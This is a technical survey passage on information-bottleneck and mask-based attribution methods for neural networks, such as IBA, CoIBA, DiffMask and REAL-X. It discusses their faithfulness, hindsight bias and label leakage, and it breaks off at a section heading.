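Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, split a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and hold one vector per token at each layer. Self-attention lets every token draw on all the others. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* puts an IBA gate after one layer of BERT, a language model with 12 layers, and adds up the information over each token's vector to get a score for that token. To test the scores, its authors removed the 11% of tokens with the highest scores from the input and ran the unmodified model again. With the gate after layer 9, the probability of the target class fell by these amounts:

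| Task | Bottleneck | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.229 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI, matched) | 0.374 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.033 |

The bottleneck outperformed two widely used attribution methods, integrated gradients and LIME, on three of these tasks. It did worse than both on news topics, where removing so few words hardly changed the prediction under any method.

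Layers 1, 8 and 9 scored best in a comparison on 1,000 film reviews. The paper suggests that layer 1 does well because tokens are still distinct there. For layers 8 and 9, it cites a finding that BERT can stop at these layers with little loss of accuracy. That finding shows that the layers contain enough information for the answer, but not that the information is still at the position of the word it came from. The removal test is better evidence for the positions because it removes words from the input. The IMDB result may be slightly too high, since the layer comparison used reviews from the same test set. For CLIP, the TIB paper uses the ninth layer, following M2IB.

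### CoIBA: one mask for many layers

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, ran IBA at one layer after another in vision transformers and got different maps of the same prediction. For one picture, the second block's map marked a barrel, the fifth's marked the top of the wheels, and the eighth's marked the bottom. They counted how often each layer gave the most faithful map for an image, and no layer stood out. Combining the maps helped only on images the classifier was confident about.

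Their method, CoIBA, gives each patch a single mask value, the "universal damping ratio", and applies it at every gated layer and to every entry of the patch's vector. The 12-layer ViT-B has 196 patches, so it needs 196 values. The gates run from layer 4 to layer 12, or from 8 to 24 in the larger ViT-L. Each layer works on the masked output of the one before, so the noise builds up. If the layers only copied their input, a patch with m = 0.9 would keep 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of its signal after eight gates. If any gated layer relies on a patch, the patch's shared mask value has to stay high, so CoIBA can recover evidence that a mask fitted at a single layer drops.

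The obvious objective keeps the prediction and charges every gate for the information it passes:

maximise I(Z_L;Y) − (1/L) · Σ β_l · I(Z_(l−1);Z_l)

Here L is the number of gates, Z_l is the signal after gate l, and Z₀ is the unmasked signal at the first gate. This would require a separate β for each layer, and the layers pass very different amounts. Hong and colleagues therefore charge only the first gate:

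maximise I(Z_L;Y) − β · I(Z₀;Z₁)

They argue that the first gate's information is an upper bound on the average over all gates, because the network adds no information and each addition of noise should reduce the information shared between one gate and the next.

The second premise can fail because what two successive gates have in common includes the noise from the first. Take two units that nearly always agree, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose difference has a standard deviation of 0.1. With m = 0.5, the first gate passes about 0.8 bits. If the next layer computes the difference between the units, the independent noise makes that difference much larger than normal. The second gate then passes about 2.8 bits, almost all of them about noise. The average is 1.8 bits, well above the supposed limit of 0.8. The paper's supplement derives the Gaussian approximation for a single layer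 but not this inequality between layers. A weaker limit does hold, which is that no later gate can pass more information about the original signal than the first gate passed, provided that nothing bypasses the first gate.

Hong and colleagues also claim a guarantee that whatever CoIBA discards is unnecessary in every gated layer. This doesn't depend on the inequality. If m is zero for a patch, every gated layer gets noise at that position, so if the prediction stays the same, the signal there wasn't necessary. CoIBA's guarantee is stronger than IBA's, because with IBA a patch replaced by noise at one layer can regain information from its neighbours at the next. But information from a patch may have spread to other patches before layer 4. And because the mask has one value per patch, it seems to leave out the class token, an extra token that the last layer uses to make the prediction. Any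 information that token collected in the first few layers would then bypass the gates.

The guarantee also requires a β that preserves the prediction. Of the images that ViT-B had classified correctly, 98.8% were still classified correctly at β = 1, but only 15.2% were at β = 10. The supplement's settings table lists β = 10, but the text gives β = 1, which is the only plausible value of the two.

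On 6,000 ImageNet photographs, CoIBA did better in the deletion and insertion tests than IBA and five other methods:

| Model and test | IBA | Best other method | CoIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, deletion (lower is better) | 17.23 | 15.84 | 13.01 |
| ViT-B, insertion (higher is better) | 59.06 | 60.37 | 62.58 |
| ViT-L, deletion | 20.88 | 18.99 | 15.40 |
| ViT-L, insertion | 54.85 | 57.38 | 61.14 |

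Some of the gain probably comes from the simpler mask, since using one value per patch also improved IBA on images with low confidence. Extending the gates from layers 4 to 6 to layers 4 to 12 also lowered the deletion score, from 27.88 to 16.83, on images that ViT-B classified with over 80% confidence. Starting at layer 2 instead gave 17.30, so the benefit came from the later layers.

Results were more mixed on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures whose relevant parts are known. CoIBA scored 98.2 and IBA 71.7 on whether the map points to different parts for different classes, but IBA scored higher on all four measures of whether the map includes the parts that matter. CoIBA's extra gates add almost no time. On ViT-B, CoIBA takes 0.062 seconds per map and IBA takes 0.060.

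### What a position inside the network stands for

Even in a convolutional network, which keeps the layout of the image, a deep unit can depend on pixels well beyond those directly under it. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a VGG-like classifier whose final stage gets no input from the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the last grid, or 64% of it. A bottleneck placed there could block all nine rows without changing the prediction. But only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no effect on the prediction, because units higher in the grid depend on pixels far down the image. An analyst who enlarged the bottleneck's map to the size of the image would wrongly rule out 40% of it.

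Their tests found that Grad-CAM and related methods highlighted even pixels that the classifier can't use. A bottleneck should avoid this error because keeping the gates open for those pixels doesn't help the classifier's prediction, but it could still leave out pixels that the classifier does use.

In a transformer, any token can draw on any other from the first layer. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to each hidden token in BERT. The median contribution of an input token to the hidden token at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. So even at layer 1, where the bottleneck paper describes tokens as distinct, most of the contribution typically comes from other tokens.

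The original token was still the largest single contributor at most positions, but not at 18% of positions in layer 6 and 30% in the last two layers. A simple trained mapping could also recover the original token at 93% of positions in the last layer. This helps explain why removing high-scoring words works as well as it does. But the score doesn't measure the original word alone, because a hidden token can be recognisable as "film" even when most of its content comes from the rest of the review.

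In a vision transformer, a token may not describe the image patch at its position. According to *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), large models use some patches of plain background to store information about the whole image, and discard the local detail there. A classifier given only one of these tokens did much better than one given an ordinary token. A bottleneck might therefore let through the token for a patch of empty sky. The map would correctly show that the second stage can use that token, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the sky mattered.

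The positions of such tokens have little to do with the content under them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons and shows that an experimenter can move them elsewhere in the image. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) shifted the crop of a photograph by one patch and compared the region the two crops shared. In one CLIP model, the pattern of attention to these tokens moved by 5.4 patch widths on average, compared with 2.5 for the other tokens. An analyst can use this check by refitting the mask on a slightly shifted crop and distrusting any marked region that doesn't move with the picture.

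Ordinary-looking features can also be most active away from the part of the image that causes them. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature in a CLIP model that they call "Despair". It was most active at a patch of floor in the background, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture activated it, and only when there was also a frowning face. They inspected 100 features at each layer by hand and found that about 14% were displaced in this way at layer 22 and hardly any before layer 9, although such judgments are subjective.

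Registers are extra tokens that belong to no patch, so a network can store global information in them instead of in the patch tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) points out that registers may not be enough in larger models. They also create a new problem for mapping, because information that passes through a register has no location on the image. Another option is to limit the exchange of information between patches during training, as *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) does.

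For a trained network, a map from a deep layer supports the claim that the second stage can reach its answer from the signals at the marked positions in that layer. It doesn't identify the pixels that produced those signals. To show that a region of the photograph is enough, the analyst has to mask the rest of the photograph and run the whole classifier again.

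## Masks predicted by a second network, and how they can leak the answer

Suppose a network has to decide whether a row of digits contains more 8s than 1s. Given the row 8 3 1 8 5 8, it answers yes. A search for the smallest sufficient set would keep a single 8, because a row with one 8 and no 1s gets the same answer. But a network that is right on nearly every row must take all the 8s and 1s into account. The search can discard most of them only because it checks each candidate mask against the final answer. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. The bias affects any mask fitted to a single input by checking the output, including IBA's.

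One remedy is to train a mask predictor that selects what to drop using only the information available partway through the network. But this introduces a risk of leakage, in which the pattern of open and shut units encodes the answer for the second stage, regardless of what the open units contain.

### DiffMask

DiffMask, the method of De Cao and colleagues, explains a finished language model in three steps.

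1. Run the model on the full text and save its hidden states, one vector per token at each layer.
2. Attach a small network to the word embeddings and to each layer up to a chosen layer ℓ. Each small network reads the states computed so far and votes 1 to keep a token or 0 to drop it. The mask value m is the product of the votes, so a single vote to drop is enough.
3. Replace the dropped tokens in the input with a fill n, run the model again from the start, and compare the two outputs.

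Masked tokens are replaced with a learned vector that is the same for every text. The small networks are trained to leave as few tokens unmasked as possible while keeping the divergence between the classifier's outputs on the original and masked texts below a limit. Hard Concrete gates make the number of unmasked tokens trainable. The analyst sets the limit instead of β, and training adjusts the weight, weakening the penalty when the outputs differ too much and strengthening it when they are close. Because the weight is shared across the dataset, individual texts may still exceed the limit.

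Raising ℓ can only remove tokens, so each token has a layer at which it drops out. If a token drops out at layer 5, the states up to layer 5 contain enough information for a small network to predict that the token is dispensable. This interpretation only makes sense if the small networks are simple, because a powerful one could count the digits itself from the embeddings and drop most of them before the model had counted anything.

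A second version masks the hidden states instead of the input. It reads the states at one layer, replaces some of them with a replacement vector learned for that layer, and runs the remaining layers. This shows where the model stores the information it still needs, whereas the first version shows which words it can do without.

### A task with a known answer

De Cao and colleagues tested the second version on the digit task, where they could work out what the map should look like. Their network first processes each digit together with the query (the two digits to compare), without seeing the rest of the row, so this stage can't count. A plot of its two-dimensional states showed that it separates digits in the query from all others. A recurrent layer then reads these states in order and must do the counting. Since the network is right more than 99% of the time, the relevance should be spread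 evenly over all the states for the two queried digits.

They measured how far each method's map was from this target, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence that runs from 0 to 0.69 nats:

| Method | Divergence from the correct map |
|---|---|
| Exact search for the smallest set | 0.27 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.27 |
| An earlier noise-based method for text | 0.24 |
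| IBA, fitted to each input | 0.18 |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |

The first version also behaved as expected on the input digits. It kept every digit when it had only the embeddings to read, and just the queried ones after the first stage.

The perfect score partly reflects the design of the test. The states at this point show whether a digit is in the query but not how many times that digit appears, so a small network reading one state has no basis for preferring one 8 to another. This is also why the predictor's input is limited. When De Cao and colleagues removed the predictor and fitted the same gates to a single question about a text, the result resembled that of an exact search. So neither the Hard Concrete gates nor the count prevented hindsight bias.

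### What DiffMask found in BERT

DiffMask masked 46.3% of the input tokens to a 12-layer BERT model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and the model's F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) went from 37.9% to 38.3%. Masking 67.6% of the hidden states gave an F1 score of 38.9%. Individual predictions may have changed even though the score stayed steady, but these figures rule out an overall drop in performance. The maps were also stable over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for inputs and 0.03 for hidden states.

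DiffMask could drop articles, punctuation and pronouns from the input, but had to keep adjectives and nouns. It kept strongly positive and negative words through more layers than neutral ones. It could also drop the markers at the start and end of the text from the input, but their hidden states were the most important. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the model collects information about the sentence in the end marker.

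The start marker provides another test with a known answer, because the final classification uses only that marker's last state. DiffMask gave this state the highest score in 99% of cases, and IBA did in 71%.

The clearest case of hindsight bias comes from a 24-layer BERT that answers questions by marking a span in a passage. One question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. The passage says they practised at Stanford University, and it also names the Panthers' practice facility and both teams' hotels. Exact search keeps "Stanford University" and deletes nearly everything else, including the question, so the model has little else to mark. IBA also gave most of the relevance to the answer.

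Averaged over the layers, DiffMask kept the question, the verb "practice" in both sentences, and all the names that could have been answers. It masked "Santa Clara Marriott" only after 13 to 16 layers. Across the dataset, it masked conjunctions and prepositions almost at once, proper nouns usually after layer 14, and punctuation after layer 17. In the upper layers, it could mask over 95% of the tokens and still preserve the model's answer more than 90% of the time. When the model answered wrongly, DiffMask left the tokens of the correct answer unmasked in about 60% of cases, which suggests that they were still candidates.

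These layer numbers depend on what the small networks can extract. Information that makes the hotel dispensable might be present at layer 8 in a form that they can't use. Near the top of the model, the states already contain the answer, so a map from the last layer can shrink towards the answer span, just as a fitted mask does. The order in which tokens drop out is more informative than any single layer's map.

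### The Readout Bottleneck

Schulz and colleagues also trained a mask predictor for IBA, which they call the Readout Bottleneck. The image first passes through the unmodified classifier. The readout network collects activations from several depths, resizes them to the bottleneck layer's grid, and combines them position by position in three small layers to produce the mask. The classifier then runs again, applying this mask with the usual noise. They trained the readout network on the ImageNet training set for 20 epochs.

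The Readout Bottleneck does not need to be fitted again for each image, but its maps scored lower. In the tests below, "degradation" is the area between two curves, one from removing the least relevant 8 × 8 tiles first and the other from removing the most relevant first. "Box" is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside a box drawn around the object. Higher is better for both.

| Mask | ResNet-50, degradation | VGG-16, degradation | ResNet-50, box | VGG-16, box |
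|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to each image | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Readout Bottleneck | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

Schulz and colleagues trained the readout network only with β = 10/k, the value that had worked best for fitted masks, so tuning β might close some of the gap. The readout network also must be retrained whenever the classifier changes.

De Cao and colleagues object that the readout network takes input from layers after the bottleneck, where the classifier's answer is largely determined, so its masks are as prone to hindsight bias as fitted ones. The objection is fair if the map is meant to show how the prediction develops, but it matters less if the analyst only wants to know which signals at the bottleneck are enough to produce that prediction.

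### When the classifier adapts to the mask predictor

DiffMask and the Readout Bottleneck both leave the classifier fixed, so it can't learn a code based on which units are open. Two widely used methods, L2X (2018) and INVASE (2019), lack this protection because they train a mask predictor together with a new classifier that receives only masked inputs. Both networks share one objective, which rewards accurate predictions and limits the number of open features. L2X opens at most a fixed number k of features for every input, while INVASE gives each feature its own probability of staying open and penalises the number that are open. The labels can come from the data or from an existing model the analyst wants to explain.

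In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X on the MNIST digits with k = 1. It reached 96.0% accuracy from one pixel per image, against 97.8% for a classifier that saw all 784. The position of the chosen pixel can identify the digit, even though its brightness can't. Choosing one of 784 positions can convey up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only about 3.3. The mask predictor can recognise the digit itself and reveal one particular pixel for every 0, another for every 1, and so on, so the classifier only needs to learn which pixel stands for which digit.

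Jethani and colleagues prove that this is the best solution to the objective. Their lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that each open feature adds to the penalty. Under these assumptions, the optimal solution opens at most one feature per input. With D features, there are D + 1 masks with at most one open feature, which is enough to give each class its own mask. The prediction is then as good as possible. Any solution that opened more features would have a higher penalty, so strengthening the sparsity penalty doesn't prevent the code.

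The argument also applies to uncertain labels, because each mask can stand for a list of class probabilities, such as 70% for a 4 and 30% for a 9. There are 307,721 different masks with at most two pixels, so a code can express small differences in uncertainty without using the brightness of any pixel.

Training doesn't always find this optimum. INVASE selected nearly the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation. BASE-X, a jointly trained method they built for comparison, selected only a few pixels or none for some 1s and 7s, and an empty mask can also encode the class.

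### The feature that decides which others matter

Leakage can also produce a map that looks sensible but leaves out something important. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a blood protein, rises when the heart is injured. If it is high, a heart scan is informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A jointly trained method can show the heart scan for patients with high troponin and the X-ray for those with normal troponin. The classifier can then infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so the mask can leave troponin out. A doctor looking at the map would not learn that troponin mattered for every patient.

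The paper's second lemma states this for any process that works like a decision tree, provided each branch ends in a different set of features. Showing only the features at the end of a branch gives the same predictions as also showing the features used to choose it, with a smaller penalty. The best solution therefore omits features that serve only to choose a branch.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding in a way that covers both kinds of failure. An explanation encodes if the label still depends on which features the method chose once the values of those features are known. In the paper's example, a, b and c are three fair coin flips. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. An explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0.

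Suppose the explanation shows a = 1. Someone who knows only that a is 1 should give the label 1 a probability of 0.7, the average of 0.9 (if c is 1) and 0.5 (if c is 0). Someone who also knows the rule for choosing which feature to show can infer that c is 1 and should give a probability of 0.9. On average, the choice of feature provides about 0.15 bits of information about the label beyond what the feature's value provides.

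### Training on random masks

To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on randomly masked inputs. Each feature stays open with probability one half, whatever the input or label, so the pattern of the mask contains no information and EVAL-X has to use the values. They then give it the masked inputs chosen by the method under test. On MNIST, the results were:

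| Method | Accuracy of its own classifier | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X's accuracy on images masked by L2X is close to chance. Retraining a classifier on those masked images would not have revealed the problem, because the new classifier could learn the same code.

REAL-X uses the same idea to fix the problem. It trains its classifier on random masks, then trains the mask predictor on that classifier's predictions. The classifier never adapts to the mask predictor's choices, so it can't learn an arbitrary code. In three synthetic tests where the sign of one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X selected that feature every time. L2X selected it for 24% to 62% of inputs and INVASE for 38% to 47%. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the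 marked areas were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29. This shows that the maps are useful to doctors, but not that the classifier relies on the same evidence as they do.

The classifier in REAL-X has a harder task because it must predict from any subset of features. Jethani and colleagues link this to the larger share of irrelevant features that REAL-X selects, which was 10.7% in one synthetic test, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. With 11 features there are 2,048 subsets, few enough to train a separate model for each, and EVAL-X scored only slightly lower than those models. This comparison is infeasible with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. A random mask on MNIST leaves about 392 pixels open and hardly ever fewer than 340, so EVAL-X has to extrapolate when a method opens only a handful. The conclusion about L2X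 still holds, because one pixel clearly isn't enough to identify a digit, but the score is less certain for maps with a few dozen pixels.

### Leakage that random masks miss

A mask predictor can leak even when the classifier has learned no code. The three coin flips make this easy to check. EVAL-X predicts from the values alone, and its score here is the average log-probability of the label in nats, so values nearer zero are better:

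| Features shown | Score |
|---|---|
| Always c | −0.69 |
| Always a | −0.61 |
| a if c is 1, b if c is 0 | −0.44 |
| c, and whichever of a and b it selects | −0.33 |

The last explanation doesn't encode, because it shows the feature that determines its choice. Puli and colleagues prove that, in general, an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But if the analyst allows only one feature, the encoding explanation in the third row scores better than either constant choice. So when the map has to be small, as it usually does, a good score doesn't rule out encoding.

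The same is true of REAL-X, whose mask predictor is trained to maximize the same kind of score minus β for each open feature. For β between about 0.12 and 0.25, the objective is highest when REAL-X opens one feature and hides c. With a smaller β, it is highest when c stays open. That may be why REAL-X always found the deciding feature in the synthetic tests, where β was 0.05 or 0.1, though those tests used different data.

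Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this gap. From the model, they used only the sentiment it had predicted for each film review. They then picked the ten words in the review most typical of that sentiment in the training data. EVAL-X still recovered the correct label for 83.7% of the reviews, close enough to the model's own 92.5% to pass their threshold for the test. With 100 words, the figure was 92.4%. Someone with access to EVAL-X can do the same with a single word by choosing one that makes it output the desired label. So the test can show that the selected words predict the label, but not that the model used them.

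Puli and colleagues developed a stricter test, STRIPE-X, which builds on a measure of how much the choice of features reveals about the label beyond what the features' values reveal. They proved that it ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They also used it to find encoding in explanations that large language models wrote for the sentiment of film reviews.

### Choosing without looking at the rest

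Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*, ask what a mask predictor would have to do to avoid leakage altogether. They distinguish label leakage, where the choice of features reveals something about the label beyond the values shown, from feature leakage, where it reveals something about the hidden values. One of their examples has two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label equal to their sum:

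| First feature | Second feature | What the mask shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

Each entry in the third column occurs only once, so a classifier that has learned the scheme can recover the label and both features. Yet the mask shows fewer than one feature on average.

They prove that a mask predictor leaks nothing if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the values it shows. The scheme in the table breaks this condition. The first feature is 1 in two rows, but the mask shows it in only one of them, and the hidden second feature determines which one.

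Sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR) meets the condition by choosing features in steps, starting with all of them hidden. At each step, it uses only the values already revealed to decide whether to stop and, if not, which features to reveal next. It never hides a feature again after revealing it, so a value that is still hidden at the end can't have influenced any decision.

To test whether other methods leak, they built a task with ten binary features and used linear programming to calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage for each number of open features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all exceeded this limit. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten. SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it. This confirms that REAL-X can leak, at least when it trains on every possible input, as all the methods did in this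 test.

To guarantee that its mask doesn't leak the answer, SUWR has to choose its first feature blindly, with the same probabilities for every input. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that any method without leakage must do the same if the map may contain only one feature and all combinations of feature values can occur. If a bird could be anywhere in a picture, a blind first choice will often land on background, which then can't be removed from the final map. SUWR also calls its mask predictor once per step, which is slow for large inputs. For small pictures of clothing, Oosterhuis and colleagues reduced the number of steps by revealing pixels in patches of nine.

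In synthetic tests with a deciding feature, SUWR always found that feature and opened at least 97% of the relevant features. But these tests suit a blind start, because the same feature is the right first choice for every input, and SUWR learned to open it first. The clothing pictures are a better test. On them, SUWR was more accurate than REAL-X with the same number of patches, and it recognised one pair of trousers from two patches. The classifier received nothing else, so those two patches are all it used for that picture.

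### Random fills and switch features

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) traces the leak to the values that replace hidden features. It studies switch features, which affect the label only through which part of their range they fall in. In one example, a café's profit depends on hot chocolate below 20 °C and on iced drinks above it. A method that fills hidden features with zeros can hide the temperature on every warm day and show it on cold days, and the classifier learns to treat the zero as "warm".

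Their theorem shows that this trick always improves the objective when the fill is a fixed value that real data don't take. The predictions stay the same, while the penalty falls by one feature on every input where the switch is hidden. The method can hide the switch on at least the share of inputs that fall in the switch's most common range. If the switch is the sign of a normally distributed feature with mean zero, that is half of the inputs. Training may fail to find the trick, or may find one that hides the feature even more often. Over 20 runs, however, INVASE marked the switch as important for a median of about 51% of inputs, close to the predicted half, and L2X for about 58%.

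Hide&Seek trains both networks together but fills the masked parts of the input with random values. One network outputs a fractional mask, and the other predicts the label from the masked input. The random values are drawn afresh each time from each feature's own distribution. The loss is the cross-entropy plus an L1 penalty on the mask. The penalty's weight grows with the square of training time, from almost nothing to its full value, so that the networks learn to predict before the penalty pushes the mask to be sparse. Because every step is smooth, ordinary gradient descent can train the whole system.

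It found the switch for a median of 100% of inputs, as did REAL-X. Training and explaining took about 5 seconds on the synthetic data, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

A mask can leak the answer even if every mask value is exactly 0 or 1 and the fill comes from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. Ellinson and colleagues argue that this is impossible because the classifier would receive inputs that look exactly like real ones. But their proof assumes that the set of hidden features is fixed, when in practice it depends on the input. For example, an independent feature might be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the mask predictor might keep it when it is 0 and replace it with a random draw when it is 1. The original must then have been 1 if the classifier receives a 1, and was 1 with probability one third if it receives a 0. The classifier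 therefore gets about 0.31 bits of information about the original value even though the fill comes from the correct distribution, compared with one full bit if the fill were a recognisable fixed value.

Random fills therefore weaken the trick but don't eliminate it. The classifier now loses accuracy if the mask hides the switch, and in the tests that loss was evidently greater than the benefit of hiding it.

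In practice, Hide&Seek draws each fill value independently, ignoring correlations between features. This can produce combinations that never occur in real data, which a classifier could learn to recognise. Ellinson and colleagues tested for this by giving every pair of features the same correlation, up to 0.9, and Hide&Seek still found the switch for more than 99.4% of inputs on average.

A harder test used real features, the bills and payments of credit card customers, with the customer's age as the switch and artificial labels so that the relevant features were known. In the three settings with a switch, Hide&Seek found 87% to 96% of the relevant features, more than INVASE or REAL-X, but 28% to 39% of the features it marked were irrelevant. In one setting without a switch, INVASE found every relevant feature and marked no others, while Hide&Seek found 67%, and 26% of those it marked were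 irrelevant.

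## Bottlenecks built in during training

L2X and Hide&Seek train a new classifier along with the mask, so the classifier never learns to work without it. The same is true of any built-in bottleneck, so there is no open question, as there is with post-hoc bottlenecks, about whether the network still uses the blocked signal when the gates are absent. The later layers also learned from masked signals, so the fill resembles the inputs they were trained on. The drawback is that the map explains a different model, which may be less accurate.

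Suppose an engineer trains the road-sign classifier with a penalty on open units from the start. Colour alone identifies every stop sign in the training photographs, so training can end with a network that uses only colour. A map of colour then covers everything the network uses. But this network will miss a faded sign that the original would have recognised by its eight sides, and the map does not show how the original works.

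### Early designs

Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, trained one network to hide as much of a picture as possible and another to name the class from what is still visible. Each pixel is either fully visible or fully hidden, because a classifier could learn to amplify dimmed pixels. A third network compresses and reconstructs the masked picture to estimate how much information it contains, and that estimate is the penalty. A large plain area compresses well, so showing it can add less to the penalty than showing a small patch of detail.

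In one test, a small digit determined the class of each picture, and one or three larger digits were distractors. Most masks hid nearly everything except the area around the small digit. Accuracy usually reached about 95% with one distractor and 90% with three. Every pixel opened if β was too small and shut if it was too large, so Zhmoginov and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep the compression loss within a chosen range. On photographs of house numbers, where the task was to count the digits, a low target for this loss often produced stripes across the picture, presumably because regular stripes are easy to compress. The masks could also leak the class, so the researchers opened random extra areas during training to counter this.

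*InfoMask* (Asgari Taghanaki, Havaei and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to chest X-rays, to find signs of pneumonia without training on marked examples. The network computes the mean and spread of a Gaussian for each position, draws a random value from it, squeezes that value into the range from 0 to 1 and subtracts a threshold. Anything below the threshold becomes exactly zero. The penalty is the KL divergence of these Gaussians from a standard Gaussian.

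On average, 44% of the area that InfoMask marked lay inside the boxes drawn around the disease. Grad-CAM reached 12% on a baseline network of similar design and 34% on CheXNet, which has ten times as many parameters as InfoMask. But InfoMask missed about 80% of the area inside the boxes, so its maps are better for locating the disease than for showing its extent. With an L1 penalty in place of the KL divergence, the maps missed 99%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues chose the threshold and the final version of the network by localisation error on validation images, which requires some boxes. The bottleneck hardly affected accuracy, which was 82.5%, compared with 82.2% for the baseline and 84.0% for CheXNet.

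### A prior that sets the share of text kept

Paranjape and colleagues penalise the model when the share of sentences it keeps departs from a set rate, called a sparse prior. This rate can come from human annotators. If they typically mark 20% of a text as evidence, the analyst sets the prior to 20%, and at test time the model keeps the top-scoring 20% of the sentences. A second network then answers from those sentences alone.

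The obvious alternative is to penalise the number of open sentences only while it exceeds the target. The table shows the share of sentences each penalty left open and the task scores (weighted F1, in per cent) for the prior and for a model that reads the full text.

| Task | Target share | Capped count | Sparse prior | Score, full text | Score, sparse prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 20% | 17% | 21% | 89.5 | 84.7 |
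| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 25% | 11% | 26% | 66.8 | 62.1 |
| Film reviews | 40% | 38% | 42% | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 20% | 4% | 22% | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Medical trial results | 20% | 10% | 20% | 52.1 | 46.3 |

Unlike a capped count, the sparse prior pushes the share back up when it falls below the target, because it also penalizes a sentence that is certain to be shut. The prior gave better task scores than the capped count on all five tasks.

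The model with the sparse prior still scored up to 7 points below the one given the full text. But leaving out text does not always lower the score. A model trained and tested only on the sentences marked by annotators scored 91.8 on fact checking and 97.0 on film reviews, better than with the full text. These scores may be inflated, because the annotators' choice of sentences can leak the answer. When Paranjape and colleagues used human marks for a quarter of the training examples, the score rose to 88.8 on fact checking but only to 85.4 on film reviews. Training on such marks shifts the map towards evidence that people find convincing, though the second network is still given only the selected sentences.

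*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) still applies the same sparse-prior penalty, now to masks over time series, as a tractable substitute for mutual information.

### A different number of units for each input

*Sparsity-Inducing Categorical Prior Improves Robustness of the Information Bottleneck* (Samaddar, Madireddy and colleagues, 2023) introduces SparC-IB, a method that lets the number of open units vary from one input to the next. These are the latent units of a compressed code like that of Alemi and colleagues. The method's spike-and-slab prior combines a spike at exactly zero for shut units with a broad Gaussian slab for open ones.

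The units open in a fixed order. For each input, the encoder predicts a distribution over the number d of units to use. The first d units then pass their noisy values, and the rest are zero. An input can't use the eighth unit without the first seven, so training tends to put the most useful information in the earliest units. The penalty is the usual information cost of the open units plus the divergence of the predicted distribution of d from a prior.

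With three units, for example, one of the priors that Samaddar and colleagues tried gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to using one, two or three. An input certain to use only the first unit adds log₂(1/0.6) ≈ 0.7 bits to the second part of the penalty, while one certain to use all three adds 3.3 bits. Their other prior gives 30%, 40% and 30%, which discourages both very short and very long codes.

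The flexibility made little difference to accuracy on clean images. SparC-IB reached 98.65% on MNIST, against 98.54% for a code with 32 units for every image, and 79.7% on ImageNet, against 79.9% for a fixed code with 1,024 units. It did improve robustness. When the researchers deliberately altered images to mislead the network, SparC-IB gave the correct class the highest average log-probability on all three datasets.

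The code is of limited use as a relevance map. On MNIST, nearly all the information about the label was in the first 15 or so units, and images of a 5 or an 8 typically used a different number of units from other digits. But the number each digit used changed with the random seed for training, so it doesn't measure how complicated the digit is. Samaddar and colleagues also looked for meaningful features in the units common to all digits and found none.

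### One channel per feature

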